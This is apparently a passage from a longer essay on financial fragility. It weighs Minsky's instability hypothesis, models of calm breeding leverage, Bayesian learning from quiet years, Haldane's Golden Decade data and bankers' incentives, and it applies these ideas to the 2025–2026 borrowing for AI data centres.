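Each firm can save 20 a year by borrowing short. It correctly estimates a 2% chance each year that lenders will refuse to renew, forcing it to sell assets in a hurry and lose 400. The expected cost is 8 a year, less than the saving, so the firm borrows short. Other firms make the same calculation. Once most of them depend on short loans, a refusal forces them all to sell at the same time, and each loses 800. The expected cost is now 16 a year, which is still less than 20, so no firm has a reason to change. Every firm knows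 the odds and the losses, yet a refusal now does far more damage than when only a few firms borrowed short.

Disaster myopia and Minsky's mechanism call for different remedies. If firms already estimate the danger correctly, reminding them of the last crisis would do nothing, and only a limit on short-term debt, or a charge for it, would change their borrowing. The two explanations also predict different evidence. If Minsky's mechanism works alone, debts should become shorter-term or larger relative to income during a calm period while estimates of danger stay the same.

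### Models of calm and leverage

Economists have since built models in which calm makes a financial system more fragile even though nobody forgets the past. In *A Macroeconomic Model with a Financial Sector*, Markus Brunnermeier and Yuliy Sannikov (2014) describe an economy with two groups. Experts run businesses well but have limited wealth, so they borrow from households, who run businesses less well. After a bad shock, the experts have to sell some of their assets. Households will pay less for these assets, so prices fall, and the experts lose more money and have to sell more.

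The model therefore has two sources of risk, the original shocks and the price falls that forced sales cause. If the original shocks become milder, experts respond by borrowing more and keeping a thinner cushion of wealth. Forced sales remain just as possible, so violent crises persist even when the original shocks are very small. Brunnermeier and Sannikov call this the volatility paradox, volatility being the size of typical swings in a price or an income. The paradox arises even though everyone in the model calculates the probabilities correctly. Brunnermeier and Sannikov also found that tools for sharing risk, such as securitisation, may lead to higher leverage and more frequent crises.

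This fits Minsky's view only in part. The paradox comes from comparing a calm economy with a turbulent one, whereas Minsky described a single economy that becomes fragile as quiet years pass. In the model, a run of good luck within any one economy makes the experts richer and moves them further from a crisis.

*Endogenous and Systemic Risk* (2013), by Jon Danielsson, Hyun Song Shin and Jean-Pierre Zigrand, comes closer to describing a process that unfolds over time. In their model, banks limit their size according to measured risk. Suppose a bank with $10 of capital must be able to absorb a loss of two and a half standard deviations. If the standard deviation of its assets' annual returns, the usual measure of volatility, is 4%, the bank must be able to absorb a 10% loss and can hold $100 of assets. After some quiet years, the measured figure drops to 2%. The bank then only has to be able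 to absorb a 5% loss, so the same $10 supports $200 of assets. As many banks buy, prices rise smoothly, which lowers measured risk further.

Then the assets lose 2%, an ordinary loss even for a calm period, leaving the bank with $196 of assets and $6 of capital. If measured volatility returns to 4%, the rule allows it only $60 of assets, so it must sell $136 worth, more than two-thirds of what it owns. Other banks have to sell at the same time, which pushes prices down and measured risk up. This can happen without any banker being careless. But as Haldane's complaint about risk models fitted to recent data suggests, the rule can leave out earlier crises even if the bankers remember them, so this mechanism is not wholly separate from forgetting.

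*A Reconsideration of Minsky's Financial Instability Hypothesis*, by Sudipto Bhattacharya, Charles Goodhart, Dimitrios Tsomocos and Alexandros Vardoulakis (2015), models how confidence grows. In the model, investors don't know how likely good times are, so they learn from experience by Bayes' rule. After enough good outcomes, they borrow more and move into riskier projects.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how good years can lead an investor to take more risk. A safe project always returns 4%. A risky one returns 10% in a good year and loses 30% in a bad one. An investor who has seen one bad year in five expects the risky project to return 2% on average and chooses the safe one. After two more good years, the record is one bad year in seven, the risky project's expected return rises to about 4.3%, and the investor switches. The next bad year will bring a loss of 30% instead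 of a gain of 4%, and borrowing magnifies the difference. The investor has drawn a fair conclusion from the evidence, so in this model calm can be evidence of safety and still make the next crisis worse. Bhattacharya and colleagues add that each borrower ignores how its own risk of default raises the cost of borrowing for everyone else, which gives regulators a reason to intervene even if nobody has made a mistake.

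These models show that Minsky's claim is coherent and doesn't require foolish borrowers. But each model depends on assumptions its builders chose, so they can't show that real crises happen this way.

### Vercelli's reply to the critics

Many economists dismissed Minsky because he never spelled out his assumptions or derived his conclusions from them. Vercelli (2009), in *Minsky Moments, Russell Chickens, and Gray Swans*, cites the economist James Tobin as a prominent source of this charge of "implicit theorizing". Vercelli accepts the charge but doesn't think it justifies dismissing Minsky. He argues that Adam Smith's invisible hand was also implicit theorizing, and that economists took almost two centuries to turn it into a complete set of axioms. The comparison shows that a vague theory may deserve more work, but it gives no reason to think Minsky's is true, since many vague theories never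 become exact.

Vercelli also criticizes the three classes. Their borders are sharp, so the hedge borrower above, which owes 90, changes class if its income slips from 91 to 89, although its condition has hardly changed. The classes also leave out firms that are insolvent but still operating, and what happens to those firms often determines how bad a crisis becomes.

He replaces the classes with two ratios. The liquidity ratio is the money a firm pays out in a period divided by the money it takes in. The solvency ratio is the same ratio over all the future periods the firm plans for, with future sums discounted to present value. A firm with a solvency ratio above 1 owes more than it can expect to earn and will fail unless it restructures or someone rescues it.

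Minsky's Ponzi label covers both insolvent firms and firms that can grow out of their debt, and the second ratio helps to distinguish them. The Ponzi borrower from the earlier example owes 1,000. If its income stays at 100 a year for ever, that income is worth about 909 when discounted at 11%, so its solvency ratio is 1.1 and it is insolvent. If its income instead grows by 3% a year, that income is worth 1,250 and the ratio is only 0.8. The firm still has to borrow to pay its interest at first, but its debt peaks at about 1,028 in the fifth year and then falls.

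Vercelli then describes how the two ratios move. Each firm has a limit for its solvency ratio, somewhere between 0.5 and 1. If the limit is 0.8, his equations are

growth rate of the liquidity ratio = −α × (solvency ratio − 0.8)

growth rate of the solvency ratio = β × (liquidity ratio − 1)

where α and β are positive numbers that measure how quickly firms adjust. A firm with a solvency ratio of 0.6 is inside its limit, and competition pushes it to spend more relative to its income. With α at 0.5, its liquidity ratio rises by 10% a year. Once it spends more than it takes in, its debts build up and its solvency ratio rises. When that passes 0.8, the firm cuts back, and eventually the cycle starts again. Biologists use equations of the same form for the rise and fall of predators and prey.

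Vercelli defines a firm's fragility as the smallest shock that would make it insolvent. A firm with a solvency ratio of 0.6 can survive a fall of up to 40% in its expected income, while one with a ratio of 0.95 can survive a fall of only 5%. If a shock makes the weakest firms insolvent, they cut their spending sharply, which reduces other firms' income and makes some of them insolvent too. Vercelli argues that euphoria makes this worse, but that the cycle would occur without it.

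His version is clearer than Minsky's and separates the debt mechanism from the psychology. But it assumes much of what it sets out to explain, because its equations make firms swing between boldness and caution forever. The solvency ratio also depends on expected future income, which nobody can observe. Two lenders will disagree about whether a firm is solvent if one expects its income to grow by 3% a year and the other expects no growth. People disagree about borrowing for artificial intelligence for the same reason.

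### The borrowing behind the AI boom

In 2025 and 2026 technology companies spent heavily on data centres and chips for AI. The largest spenders are the hyperscalers, a handful of companies that run the world's biggest data centres. Four of them, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They planned to spend $720–740 billion over the year. That is nearly three times what they spent two years earlier, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026).

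The economist L. Randall Wray, a leading follower of Minsky, expects the AI boom to end in a crash. In his talk *Minsky's Vision and the Coming AI-Induced Crash*, he points to several practices that he also sees in the years before 2008. Companies borrow through separate legal entities to keep debts off their own balance sheets. Chip suppliers invest in the firms that buy their chips. Lenders make payment-in-kind loans, advancing borrowers the money they need to make their payments. Wray identifies these loans with Ponzi finance, and they fit Minsky's definition, but he gives no figure in the talk for how much AI borrowing takes this form.

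The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) is more measured but raises some of the same concerns. It describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that trouble in one part of the financial system is now more likely to spread to another, though it reports that such spillovers had so far been limited. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reported that the Bank expected the hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, over twice the previous year's amount and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings.

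Whether this is fragile finance in Minsky's sense depends on who owes the money. The table shows each company's planned spending, from Fitzgerald, and its free cash flow, which is the cash its business generates minus its capital spending. The cash-flow figures come from *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of the companies' results.

| Company | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 | Planned capital spending, 2026 |
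|---|---|---|
| Amazon | −$33.5 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | −$9.1 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | −$2.1 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | +$18.6 billion | $170 billion |

Together the four companies spent more than $210 billion in a quarter, about $26 billion more than their businesses generated. Their businesses therefore covered roughly seven-eighths of the spending, although the companies define these figures in slightly different ways. Over twelve months, Amazon's operations generated $168.3 billion and its free cash flow was negative $42.4 billion, according to Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026). Its operations covered about 80% of its spending.

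A company with negative free cash flow is not necessarily a Ponzi borrower. Minsky's classes compare a borrower's income with the payments it has promised to make, while free cash flow also subtracts capital spending, much of which is a choice. American companies normally deduct interest before they report operating cash flow, so Amazon's $168.3 billion was already net of interest. Phillips (2026) pointed out in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* that Meta had over $82 billion in cash and securities in the quarter when its free cash flow turned negative. These companies look much more like hedge borrowers than Ponzi ones. Wray concedes that some of the biggest companies earn a great deal, but asks whether their new earnings will cover the cost of the investment. Some early evidence suggests they might. According to 王, third-quarter revenue rose by 39% at Amazon's cloud business,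 48% at Microsoft's and 103% at Google's.

Some of the spending is no longer optional, however. A company that has signed a long lease on a data centre must pay the rent even if it stops expanding. The Bank of England put the hyperscalers' potential exposure at slightly more than $4 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). That figure includes debt, leases, guarantees and promises to buy equipment, and it is not an estimate of losses.

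The Bank of England's *All chips in!* explained that before 2026 the hyperscalers had paid for most of the construction from their own cash. By July 2026, the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warned that their falling free cash flow made them more dependent on refinancing on easy terms, though most of them still had low debt ratios and high credit ratings. The rating agency S&P expects six large companies, including these four, to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027, with a recovery only by 2029. They are moving in the direction Minsky predicted, but they started from a very safe position.

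Smaller companies are more financially fragile. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, had third-quarter revenue of $3.661 billion, net interest costs of $846 million and a net loss of $709 million, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026). Adding the interest back leaves a profit of about $137 million, ignoring tax. That covers less than a fifth of the interest, which by this measure makes CoreWeave a Ponzi borrower.

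But accounting profit differs from cash flow, because CoreWeave deducts a charge each quarter for the wear and ageing of its chips without paying any cash. Before that charge, it may well earn enough to cover its interest. Yet it will eventually have to replace the chips, so leaving out the charge makes its finances look better than they are if the chips age quickly. Customers' advance payments also make its cash flow harder to judge. Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow*, put the quarter's gap in free cash flow at $7.5 billion. If CoreWeave counts the advances as operating cash, as companies usually do, its operations would have used up cash without them. It also has about $132.5 billion of unfilled orders. Vercelli's solvency ratio suits CoreWeave better than Minsky's classes, because its solvency depends on how much of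 that future income arrives.

AI borrowing also reverses the usual speculative pattern of paying for a long-lasting asset with short loans. Much AI debt runs for more than ten years, while the chips may be out of date much sooner. The Bank noted in its July report that most of this debt has paid for buildings rather than chips, but that a building can also become obsolete if it can't support the latest chips. Such a borrower needs no new loan to repay its principal for years, but it may need one to buy the new chips that will earn the money for its interest. The Bank found mixed evidence on how fast chips lose value, since shortages have kept older ones in demand.

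The large companies' cash protects them better than it protects everyone else. In Kalecki's account, one firm's investment is another firm's profit. The AI industry is an unusually clear case, because hyperscalers' spending provides the income of chipmakers and data-centre builders. If Amazon halved its capital spending, its free cash flow would soon turn positive, but its suppliers would lose income they had planned to use to pay their own debts. A strong company can therefore make itself safer through cuts that would ruin weaker ones. Wray similarly says that slower investment would be enough to cause trouble, even without a crash.

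Bank of England staff estimated how much damage a fall in AI valuations could do. In their July scenario, American share prices drop by 45% over six quarters, credit spreads rise by 3.5 percentage points and British output falls by 2.2%. British banks had already withstood worse in stress tests. The Bank added that AI companies' debts had been modest but were growing fast, so the result may not hold for long.

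The boom doesn't fit well with the view that lenders forget. A central bank has published warnings about the danger, so few people in the market can be unaware of it. Alphabet's share price fell by more than 12% in a day after its October results, and Meta's fell by 7%, because investors worried about spending, but the borrowing continued. The boom is not a clean case of Minsky's second theorem either. Companies turned to debt within about two years because they saw a huge opportunity, and they didn't need a long calm to tempt them. Lenders' terms give mixed evidence. In July spreads on highly rated bonds were still narrow despite the many new issues, as Minsky would expect in a boom. By November spreads had widened for lower-rated borrowers linked to AI, and CoreWeave had ruled out new unsecured debt for the time being (Dina, 2026, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured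 debt for now*).

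## The view that calm was fair evidence of safety

Lenders in 2006 had better grounds for confidence than lenders in 1980. American growth and inflation had been steady for two decades, recessions had become rare and mild, and economists had documented the improvement. On the learning view, lenders who lowered their estimates of risk in those years were responding to that evidence.

### How much calmer the economy became

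In *The Great Moderation*, a speech he gave as a governor of the Federal Reserve, Ben Bernanke (2004) cited findings by Olivier Blanchard and John Simon that the variability of quarterly output growth had halved since the mid-1980s and the variability of inflation had fallen by about two-thirds. The United States had gone through only two recessions since 1984, both fairly mild, compared with four in the previous fifteen years. Other rich countries' economies had become steadier at about the same time, although Japan had recently been an exception.

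Stock and Watson (2003), in *Has the Business Cycle Changed and Why?*, examined 168 economic series and dated the fall in volatility to about 1984. The standard deviation of annual American growth was 2.7 percentage points in the 1970s, 2.6 in the 1980s and 1.5 from 1990 to 2001. If growth averages 3% and follows a bell curve, a fall in the standard deviation from 2.7 points to 1.5 reduces the frequency of years in which output shrinks from about one in seven or eight to one in 44.

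### Policy, structure or luck

Bernanke discussed three explanations for the calm. The first was structural change: the economy had become better at absorbing shocks, for instance because computers helped firms manage their inventories. The second was better policy, mainly that central banks had learned to control inflation. The third was good luck, in that shocks had been fewer and smaller. Forecasters have to choose among these explanations, because luck gives no reason to expect calm to last. Bernanke made this point and added that if luck was the cause, volatility might return to the levels of the 1970s.

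Bernanke favoured better policy as the explanation for the calm after 1984. In standard models, a central bank that already does as well as it can must accept less steady output to get steadier inflation. When oil prices jump, for example, raising interest rates restrains inflation but deepens the fall in output, while cutting them does the opposite. Both inflation and output had become steadier, so either the economic environment had improved or central banks had done badly before. Bernanke thought central banks had done badly in the late 1960s and 1970s, when they were too optimistic about how low unemployment could go and blamed inflation on unions and oil producers. Central banks around the world later changed their practice at roughly the same time. He saw no equally clear decline in shocks, since tensions in the Middle East had continued and financial crises had struck several regions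 in the 1990s.

Stock and Watson's estimates gave policy a smaller role. They fitted a small model of the economy to the years 1960–78 and again to 1984–2001, then exchanged parts between the two versions. With everything from the early period, the standard deviation of growth was 2.54 points. Replacing only the early policy with the later one reduced it to 2.41. With everything from the later period, it was 1.41. They measured the improvement in variance, the square of the standard deviation, so the share due to policy was

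(2.54² − 2.41²) / (2.54² − 1.41²) = 0.14

or 14%. Other plausible assumptions mostly gave between 10% and 25%. They credited another 20–30% to luck they could identify, such as steadier commodity prices, and 40–60% to "unknown forms of good luck".

These shares are less precise than they look. In the 2002 draft, Stock and Watson put policy's contribution at 20–30%. "Unknown" luck means only that forecasting errors had shrunk for reasons they couldn't identify, and better policy may have caused some of that. Bernanke pointed out that firms pass on a rise in oil prices less readily when they expect inflation to stay low, so the same rise looks like a smaller shock in the data.

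None of these economists said the calm was sure to last. Bernanke ended by calling the debate "very much open". Stock and Watson warned that the calm might be "a hiatus before a return to more turbulent economic times". Bernanke's speech gave no estimate of how likely a banking crisis was. He was optimistic because he trusted policymakers to remember "the lessons of the 1970s", which were about inflation, whereas the coming crisis would have more in common with the 1930s.

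Public accounts were sometimes less cautious than the research. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts recalled on VoxEU that headlines credited the Bank of England's inflation target with the most stable economy in nearly 400 years. The studies behind those headlines had not attributed the stability simply to policy.

### Lucas on preventing depressions

The Nobel laureate Robert Lucas gave *Macroeconomic Priorities* as his presidential address to the American Economic Association in January 2003. He said of macroeconomics that "its central problem of depression prevention has been solved, for all practical purposes", and had been for many decades.

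His main question was a different one. He wanted to know how much people would gain if governments smoothed out the remaining ups and downs of the postwar economy. As a share of consumption, his estimate of the gain from removing them entirely was

½ × γ × σ²

where γ measures how much people dislike risk and σ is the standard deviation of consumption around its trend. American data from 1947 to 2001 gave σ = 0.032. With γ = 1, the gain is about 0.05%, or one-twentieth of 1%. Lucas concluded that tax reform offered far more.

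Those years include no depression, which is one reason the figure is so small. Suppose that consumption falls by a quarter in one year out of fifty, roughly as much as American output fell after 1929. With the same dislike of risk, preventing that fall would be worth about 0.6% of consumption, over ten times Lucas's figure. Lucas could leave such a fall out because he thought policy already prevented it, and he credited much of the postwar stability to steady growth in money and spending. His calculation can't support the claim about depressions, because it assumes that claim is true.

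Lucas had made a similar argument in 1981. Vercelli quotes him as conceding that economists still couldn't explain the Great Depression, but suggesting that it was "gradually succumbing to the Law of Large Numbers". Under that law, the frequency of an event in a long record approaches its true probability. One depression in 50 years gives an estimated rate of 2% a year, and one in 100 years gives 1%. A longer record with no further depressions lowers the estimate, but never to zero.

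When a writer for Time asked Lucas whether he had changed his view, he replied, "Why don't we wait until the recession/depression actually arrives?" In the early 1930s a third of American banks failed and prices fell by more than a quarter. No collapse on that scale followed 2008, and Crafts credits economists with knowing enough to prevent one. Lucas's claim about depressions held up better than the common belief that severe financial crises were over, but it held up because of emergency measures of a kind that few people in 2003 expected to need.

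### How far 25 quiet years should lower an estimate

A lender needs a number for the yearly chance of a shock. Statisticians often represent such an estimate with a beta distribution, which spreads belief over all the possible rates and has two parameters. One works like a count of past shocks and the other like a count of past quiet years. Beta(1, 24) therefore suits a lender who knows of one shock in 25 years and puts the yearly chance at 1/25, or 4%. Under Bayes' rule each quiet year adds one to the second count, so after n quiet years the estimate is

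1 / (25 + n)

After 25 quiet years, this lender's estimate of the risk has halved to 2%, and so has the fair charge for it, although the lender hasn't forgotten anything or reasoned incorrectly.

A lender who follows Bayes' rule lowers their estimate of the risk much more slowly than one who forgets. A forgetful lender whose estimate halves every ten years goes from 4% to 1% in 20 years, and soon afterwards charges nothing for the risk. The Bayesian lender needs 75 quiet years to reach 1% and never stops charging for it. Charging moderately less for risk after a long calm is therefore compatible with good reasoning, but charging close to zero is much harder to defend.

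The careful learner also reacts strongly when the calm ends. If a shock arrives in the 26th year, the counts become 2 and 49, and the estimate nearly doubles, from 2% to 3.9%. A jump in credit spreads after a crash therefore does not by itself show that lenders had deceived themselves before it.

Yet a correct update can still move the lender's estimate away from the true rate. If the true rate had stayed at 4%, 25 quiet years would still occur about 36% of the time (0.96 to the 25th power), and the lender would then charge half of what he should. On the learning view, this is roughly what happened to many lenders before 2007.

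The result also depends heavily on how much weight the lender gives to older evidence. Twenty-five quiet years lower the initial 4% only to 3.2% if that estimate rests on the equivalent of 100 years of records, but to 0.7% if it rests on the equivalent of five. Someone who believes that the economy changed fundamentally in the 1980s will give little weight to earlier records and will quickly become confident of safety. The belief that "this time is different" can therefore affect the starting assumptions, and so the result, even when the lender applies Bayes' rule correctly.

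Counting quiet years also assumes that the yearly chance of a crisis stays fixed. If Minsky was right, that chance rises during a calm because firms take on more debt. Lenders could also see how fast debts and house prices were growing, and a good Bayesian would have used that evidence too. This seriously weakens the learning view as a defence of what lenders did, because that view excuses only those who also considered the growth in debt and found a good reason not to worry.

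### The slow fading of the Depression

In a longer historical version of the learning view, people started out too afraid. Cogley and Sargent (2008), in *The market price of risk and the equity premium*, built on Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz's suggestion that the Great Depression had made people more afraid of economic instability. In their model, a typical consumer begins with a pessimistic view of the economy and corrects it by Bayes' rule as experience accumulates. While the pessimism lasts, the consumer demands a large extra return, called the equity premium, for holding shares instead of safe bonds. Economists had struggled to explain why this premium was so high without assuming that people were implausibly averse to risk. In the model, people have ordinary risk aversion but expect worse outcomes than they should.

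An example with invented numbers shows why such pessimism takes so long to fade. Suppose someone comes out of the 1930s with a belief of Beta(5, 20), which puts the chance of a slump in any year at 20%. The true rate is 4%, and the next fifty years bring two slumps, the expected number. Even if this person updates correctly on all fifty years, the estimate is still 7/75, or about 9%, which is more than twice the true rate.

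If this is right, risk premiums could fall for decades because investors were correcting an old mistake. The decline alone would not distinguish this from disaster myopia. But the explanation depends on the old fear having been excessive. If postwar Americans were just lucky, the generation that remembered the Depression estimated the risk more accurately, and their children's estimates got worse as they learned from the calm years.

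### Haldane's Golden Decade

The main objection to the learning view is that lenders learned from a short and unusual record. Haldane called the years from 1998 to 2007 a "Golden Decade" and compared them with much longer British records. The table gives the standard deviation of each series, in percentage points. The long records begin in 1857 for growth, inflation, unemployment and earnings, and in the 1690s for share prices.

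| British series | Golden Decade | Long record |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in output | 0.6 | 2.7 |
| Retail price inflation | 0.9 | 5.9 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.6 | 3.4 |
| Growth in earnings | 0.5 | 6.4 |
| Monthly change in share prices | 4.1 | 4.1 |

In 2009 British output fell by more than 4%. That was far worse than the once-in-25-years fall of 1.4% in the recent data, and close to the 3.8% in the long record. This is only one year, but it is a fair check because Haldane's growth data ended in 2007.

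For share prices, by contrast, ordinary volatility was the same in both records and only the extremes differed, so an investor who checked only the standard deviation would find the Golden Decade typical. Two series can have equal volatility but very different risks. A hundred months that alternate between gains and losses of 4% have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. The standard deviation is almost the same for 99 months of gains and losses of 2.7% and one month in which prices fall by 30%.

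Kurtosis measures the importance of extremes and is zero for a bell curve on the scale Haldane uses. For monthly share prices, it was 3.8 in the Golden Decade and 62.3 in the long record. However, the long record was also skewed towards gains, so some of its most extreme months must have been sharp rises, and the kurtosis exaggerates how much worse its crashes were. The long record also ran to November 2008, so it included data from the crisis that nobody had in 2007.

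Haldane translated the difference into the price of put options. A put option gives its owner the right to sell shares at a fixed price. If shares trade at 100 and the fixed price is 50, the option pays 10 if they fall to 40 and nothing if they stay above 50. It works as insurance against a crash, and its seller must charge the average payout to break even. A seller who estimated that average from the Golden Decade would have underpriced insurance against any fall from the current price by about 45%. The error was about twice as large for insurance against a halving of prices, because almost all of its value comes from extreme events that didn't occur in that decade.

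Haldane considered a five-year option sold in June 2007 that protected its buyer against falls of more than 40%. By February 2009, the seller would have had to pay about 60 times what the option had earned to cover the position. Haldane attributed roughly half of that loss to underestimating risk.

### Whether 1857 or 1693 is the right comparison

A lender in 2007 could reasonably have rejected Haldane's long records because they covered periods too different from the present. Two of the three worst months for British shares were September and October 1720, when the South Sea Bubble burst and the market consisted of a handful of companies. The record of output includes two world wars and the slump after the first. Victorian Britain had no deposit insurance, and its currency was tied to gold.

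But the third of those months was October 1987, when computers already traded shares and many of the managers of 2007 were already working. Measured against the Golden Decade, the fall that month was 6.5 standard deviations from the average, which is practically impossible on a bell curve. Managers could therefore see that a ten-year record left out something important without going back to data from 1720.

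A lender who is unsure which record applies can use both. Suppose he is 80% confident that the economy has changed and that a severe shock now has a yearly chance of only 0.4%. He gives a 20% probability to the possibility that nothing has changed and the chance is still 4%. After 25 quiet years, his confidence in the change should rise to about 91%, and his overall estimate is

0.91 × 0.4% + 0.09 × 4% = 0.72%

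Half of this danger comes from the 9% probability that nothing has changed, so even a lender who is nearly certain that conditions have improved can't ignore the old record. If he took Stock and Watson's estimates seriously, he would start with a probability of more than 20% that the calm was luck.

This also limits how far bad luck can excuse the banks. A lender who put the chance of a shock at 2% can plausibly claim to have been unlucky, but when a shock happens that was nearly impossible under a lender's model, the model is almost certainly wrong. In August 2007 David Viniar, Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer, said the bank was seeing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Haldane calculated that, on a bell curve, a daily loss of even 7.26 standard deviations should happen once in about 13.7 billion years, roughly the age of the universe.

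### Russell's chicken

No amount of past regularity can guarantee that the regularity will continue, which philosophers call the problem of induction. Bertrand Russell illustrated it in 1912 with the example of a chicken that a man feeds every day and eventually kills. The chicken is most confident of being fed on the morning it dies, because each meal has given it more reason to expect another.

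Taken alone, the example would count against all learning from regularities, which people need in order to function. The chicken's forecast was right on every day but one. In Vercelli's more useful version, a flock of chickens trusts the farmer because he has always fed them. One notices that older chickens have periodically disappeared and worries that he is fattening the flock for slaughter. The others blame a fox and point out that the farmer has promised to strengthen the fence. The worried chicken escapes that night, and the rest go to the slaughterhouse in the morning.

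The chicken that escaped also used induction, but from better evidence. It looked at what had happened to other chickens instead of at its own meals, much as Reinhart and Rogoff looked beyond one country's recent decades. It also had an idea of why the farmer was feeding them. The regular meals were part of the process that ended in slaughter, just as good years in Minsky's theory are part of the process that ends in a crisis. The other chickens' confidence would have been easier to defend if the meals had been unrelated to the slaughter.

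Vercelli adds that how far we should trust a regularity depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A landscape painter in Europe can safely leave the black paint at home, since a black swan would spoil only an afternoon's work, but a bank that has lent ten times its capital can't safely ignore an equally rare event.

### Those who warned before the crisis

In 2003, Claudio Borio and William White of the Bank for International Settlements argued at the Federal Reserve's annual symposium in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, that stable inflation wasn't good evidence of a stable financial system. Credit and asset prices might rise together for years while consumer prices stayed calm, they said, so a central bank that watched mainly inflation would see no reason to act.

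The 2005 symposium honoured Alan Greenspan, who was about to retire as chairman of the Federal Reserve. Kahn wrote in a summary for the Kansas City Fed that participants were "universal in their praise". But Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, warned in a paper that the way firms paid investment managers encouraged them to take hidden risks that would rarely cause losses but could cause enormous ones. He also thought banks might stop lending to one another in a crisis. Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, told the audience he found the paper's basic premise misguided.

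Greenspan also gave a warning in his opening speech, *Reflections on central banking* (Greenspan, 2005). The blog Skeptical Speculator (2005) quoted his description of low risk premiums as "the apparent consequence of a long period of economic stability". The Independent's *Secrets Of Success* quoted a passage in which he said that investors too often saw the resulting rise in asset prices as "structural and permanent". He accepted that part of the rise might reflect a more flexible and resilient economy. But he said that if investors became more cautious, prices would fall and people would have to sell assets to repay their debts. He added that "history has not dealt kindly" with the aftermath of long periods of low risk premiums.

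An asset that pays $5 a year for ever is worth $100 to investors who require a return of 5%. If they become nervous and require 7%, it is worth about $71, although its income hasn't changed. An owner who borrowed $80 to buy it is now insolvent. A low risk premium thus raises prices while it lasts and makes a sudden fall possible when it ends.

Greenspan accepted part of the learning view. He thought the economy might have become more resilient, but he denied that this made low premiums safe. His warning shows that someone with the same quiet record as everyone else could see the danger, but it is weaker evidence that lenders should have acted on the danger. None of these warnings included a date, and there are warnings in most booms. Greenspan had worried about "irrational exuberance" in December 1996, more than three years before American share prices peaked. The early-warning models of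 the time did not help either. Crafts notes that they indicated only trivial risks for Britain and the United States in 2007.

### The moderation after 2008

The crisis didn't clearly end the Great Moderation. During the crisis, the economist Bryan Caplan expected much of Bernanke's speech to hold up. In *Bernanke and "The Great Moderation" in Hindsight*, on Bet On It, he thought it plausible that output and inflation would still be less volatile on average after 1984 than from 1960 to 1983.

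He was right about output, at least until the pandemic. The standard deviation of annual American growth from 1984 to 2019 was about 1.7 percentage points, even with the crisis included. Stock and Watson had found 2.7 points for 1960–83, using a slightly less smooth measure. From 2010 to 2019, growth stayed between about 1.5% and 3% every year. *The Two Greatest* (2014), by María Dolores Gadea, Ana Gómez-Loscos and Gabriel Pérez-Quirós, formally tested for a change in volatility and found no evidence that the moderation had ended. In 2000, Pérez-Quirós had helped to discover the original drop in volatility.

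This favours policy and structural change over luck, since luck alone would be less likely to return so soon after such a shock. It also suggests that lenders went wrong by treating the calm as strong evidence about banking crises. *Facts and Challenges from the Great Recession for Forecasting and Macroeconomic Modeling* (Ng and Wright, 2013) describes the recession of 2007–9 as unlike most other postwar American recessions because it arose from financial trouble and the repayment of debt. Twenty years of steady growth and inflation were good evidence about ordinary recessions, and a lender who predicted in 2006 that those would stay mild had reasoned well. But they were much weaker evidence about banking crises, because the United States had had too few since the 1930s for a quiet period to show much about how often they occur.

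## The view that ignoring the risk paid

A banker who knew that the calm years were weak evidence about banking crises might still have lent freely. On the incentive view, the reason is moral hazard, which means taking more risk because someone else will bear part of the loss.

### How limited liability divides a loss

Shareholders in a limited liability company can lose their investment but don't have to pay the company's debts. Bebchuk and Spamann (2009), in *Regulating Bankers' Pay*, show how far this protected bank managers. In their example, a bank has $100 of assets, $90 of deposits and $10 of capital. Bondholders lent $4 of that capital, and a holding company owns the other $6. The holding company borrowed $2 of its $6 and got the remaining $4 from its own shareholders. The manager owns some of the holding company's shares, so any loss beyond $4 falls on other people, while the gains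 have no limit.

Suppose the manager can make a bet with a 60% chance of gaining $6 and a 40% chance of losing $12, which loses $1.20 on average. The holding company's shareholders either gain $6 or lose $4, so on average they gain $2. If the bet fails, bondholders lose $6, and depositors or the state that insures them lose $2. A manager with options to buy shares at today's price risks even less, because the options pay if the price rises and cost nothing if it falls.

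The manager in this example isn't short-sighted, because there is only one bet and one payday. Bebchuk and Spamann therefore doubted that banks could solve the problem by paying managers in shares they must hold for longer, as new American rules encouraged. Shareholders also gain from such bets, so the two proposed tying pay to a mix of the bank's shares and bonds, which would make managers lose money when bondholders did.

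### Selling insurance against a crash

Annual bonuses add a second distortion. In an invented example, a trader at a firm with $100 million of capital sells insurance against a crash that has a 4% chance of happening each year. The firm gains $10 million in a quiet year and loses $400 million in a crash. The trader receives a tenth of each year's profit, and the firm pays the rest to its shareholders as dividends.

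| | Quiet year | Crash year | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trader | +$1 million | 0 | +$0.96 million |
| Shareholders | +$9 million | −$100 million | +$4.64 million |
| Creditors or the state | 0 | −$300 million | −$12 million |
| Total | +$10 million | −$400 million | −$6.4 million |

The trader has about a 66% chance of collecting ten bonuses in ten years, and keeps the earlier bonuses even if a crash ends the trader's career. *The Wages of Failure* (Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann, 2010) found something similar at the investment banks Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers. Between 2000 and 2008, the top five executives at Bear Stearns received more than $300 million in cash bonuses, and those at Lehman received more than $150 million. Neither group had to return any of it when the banks collapsed.

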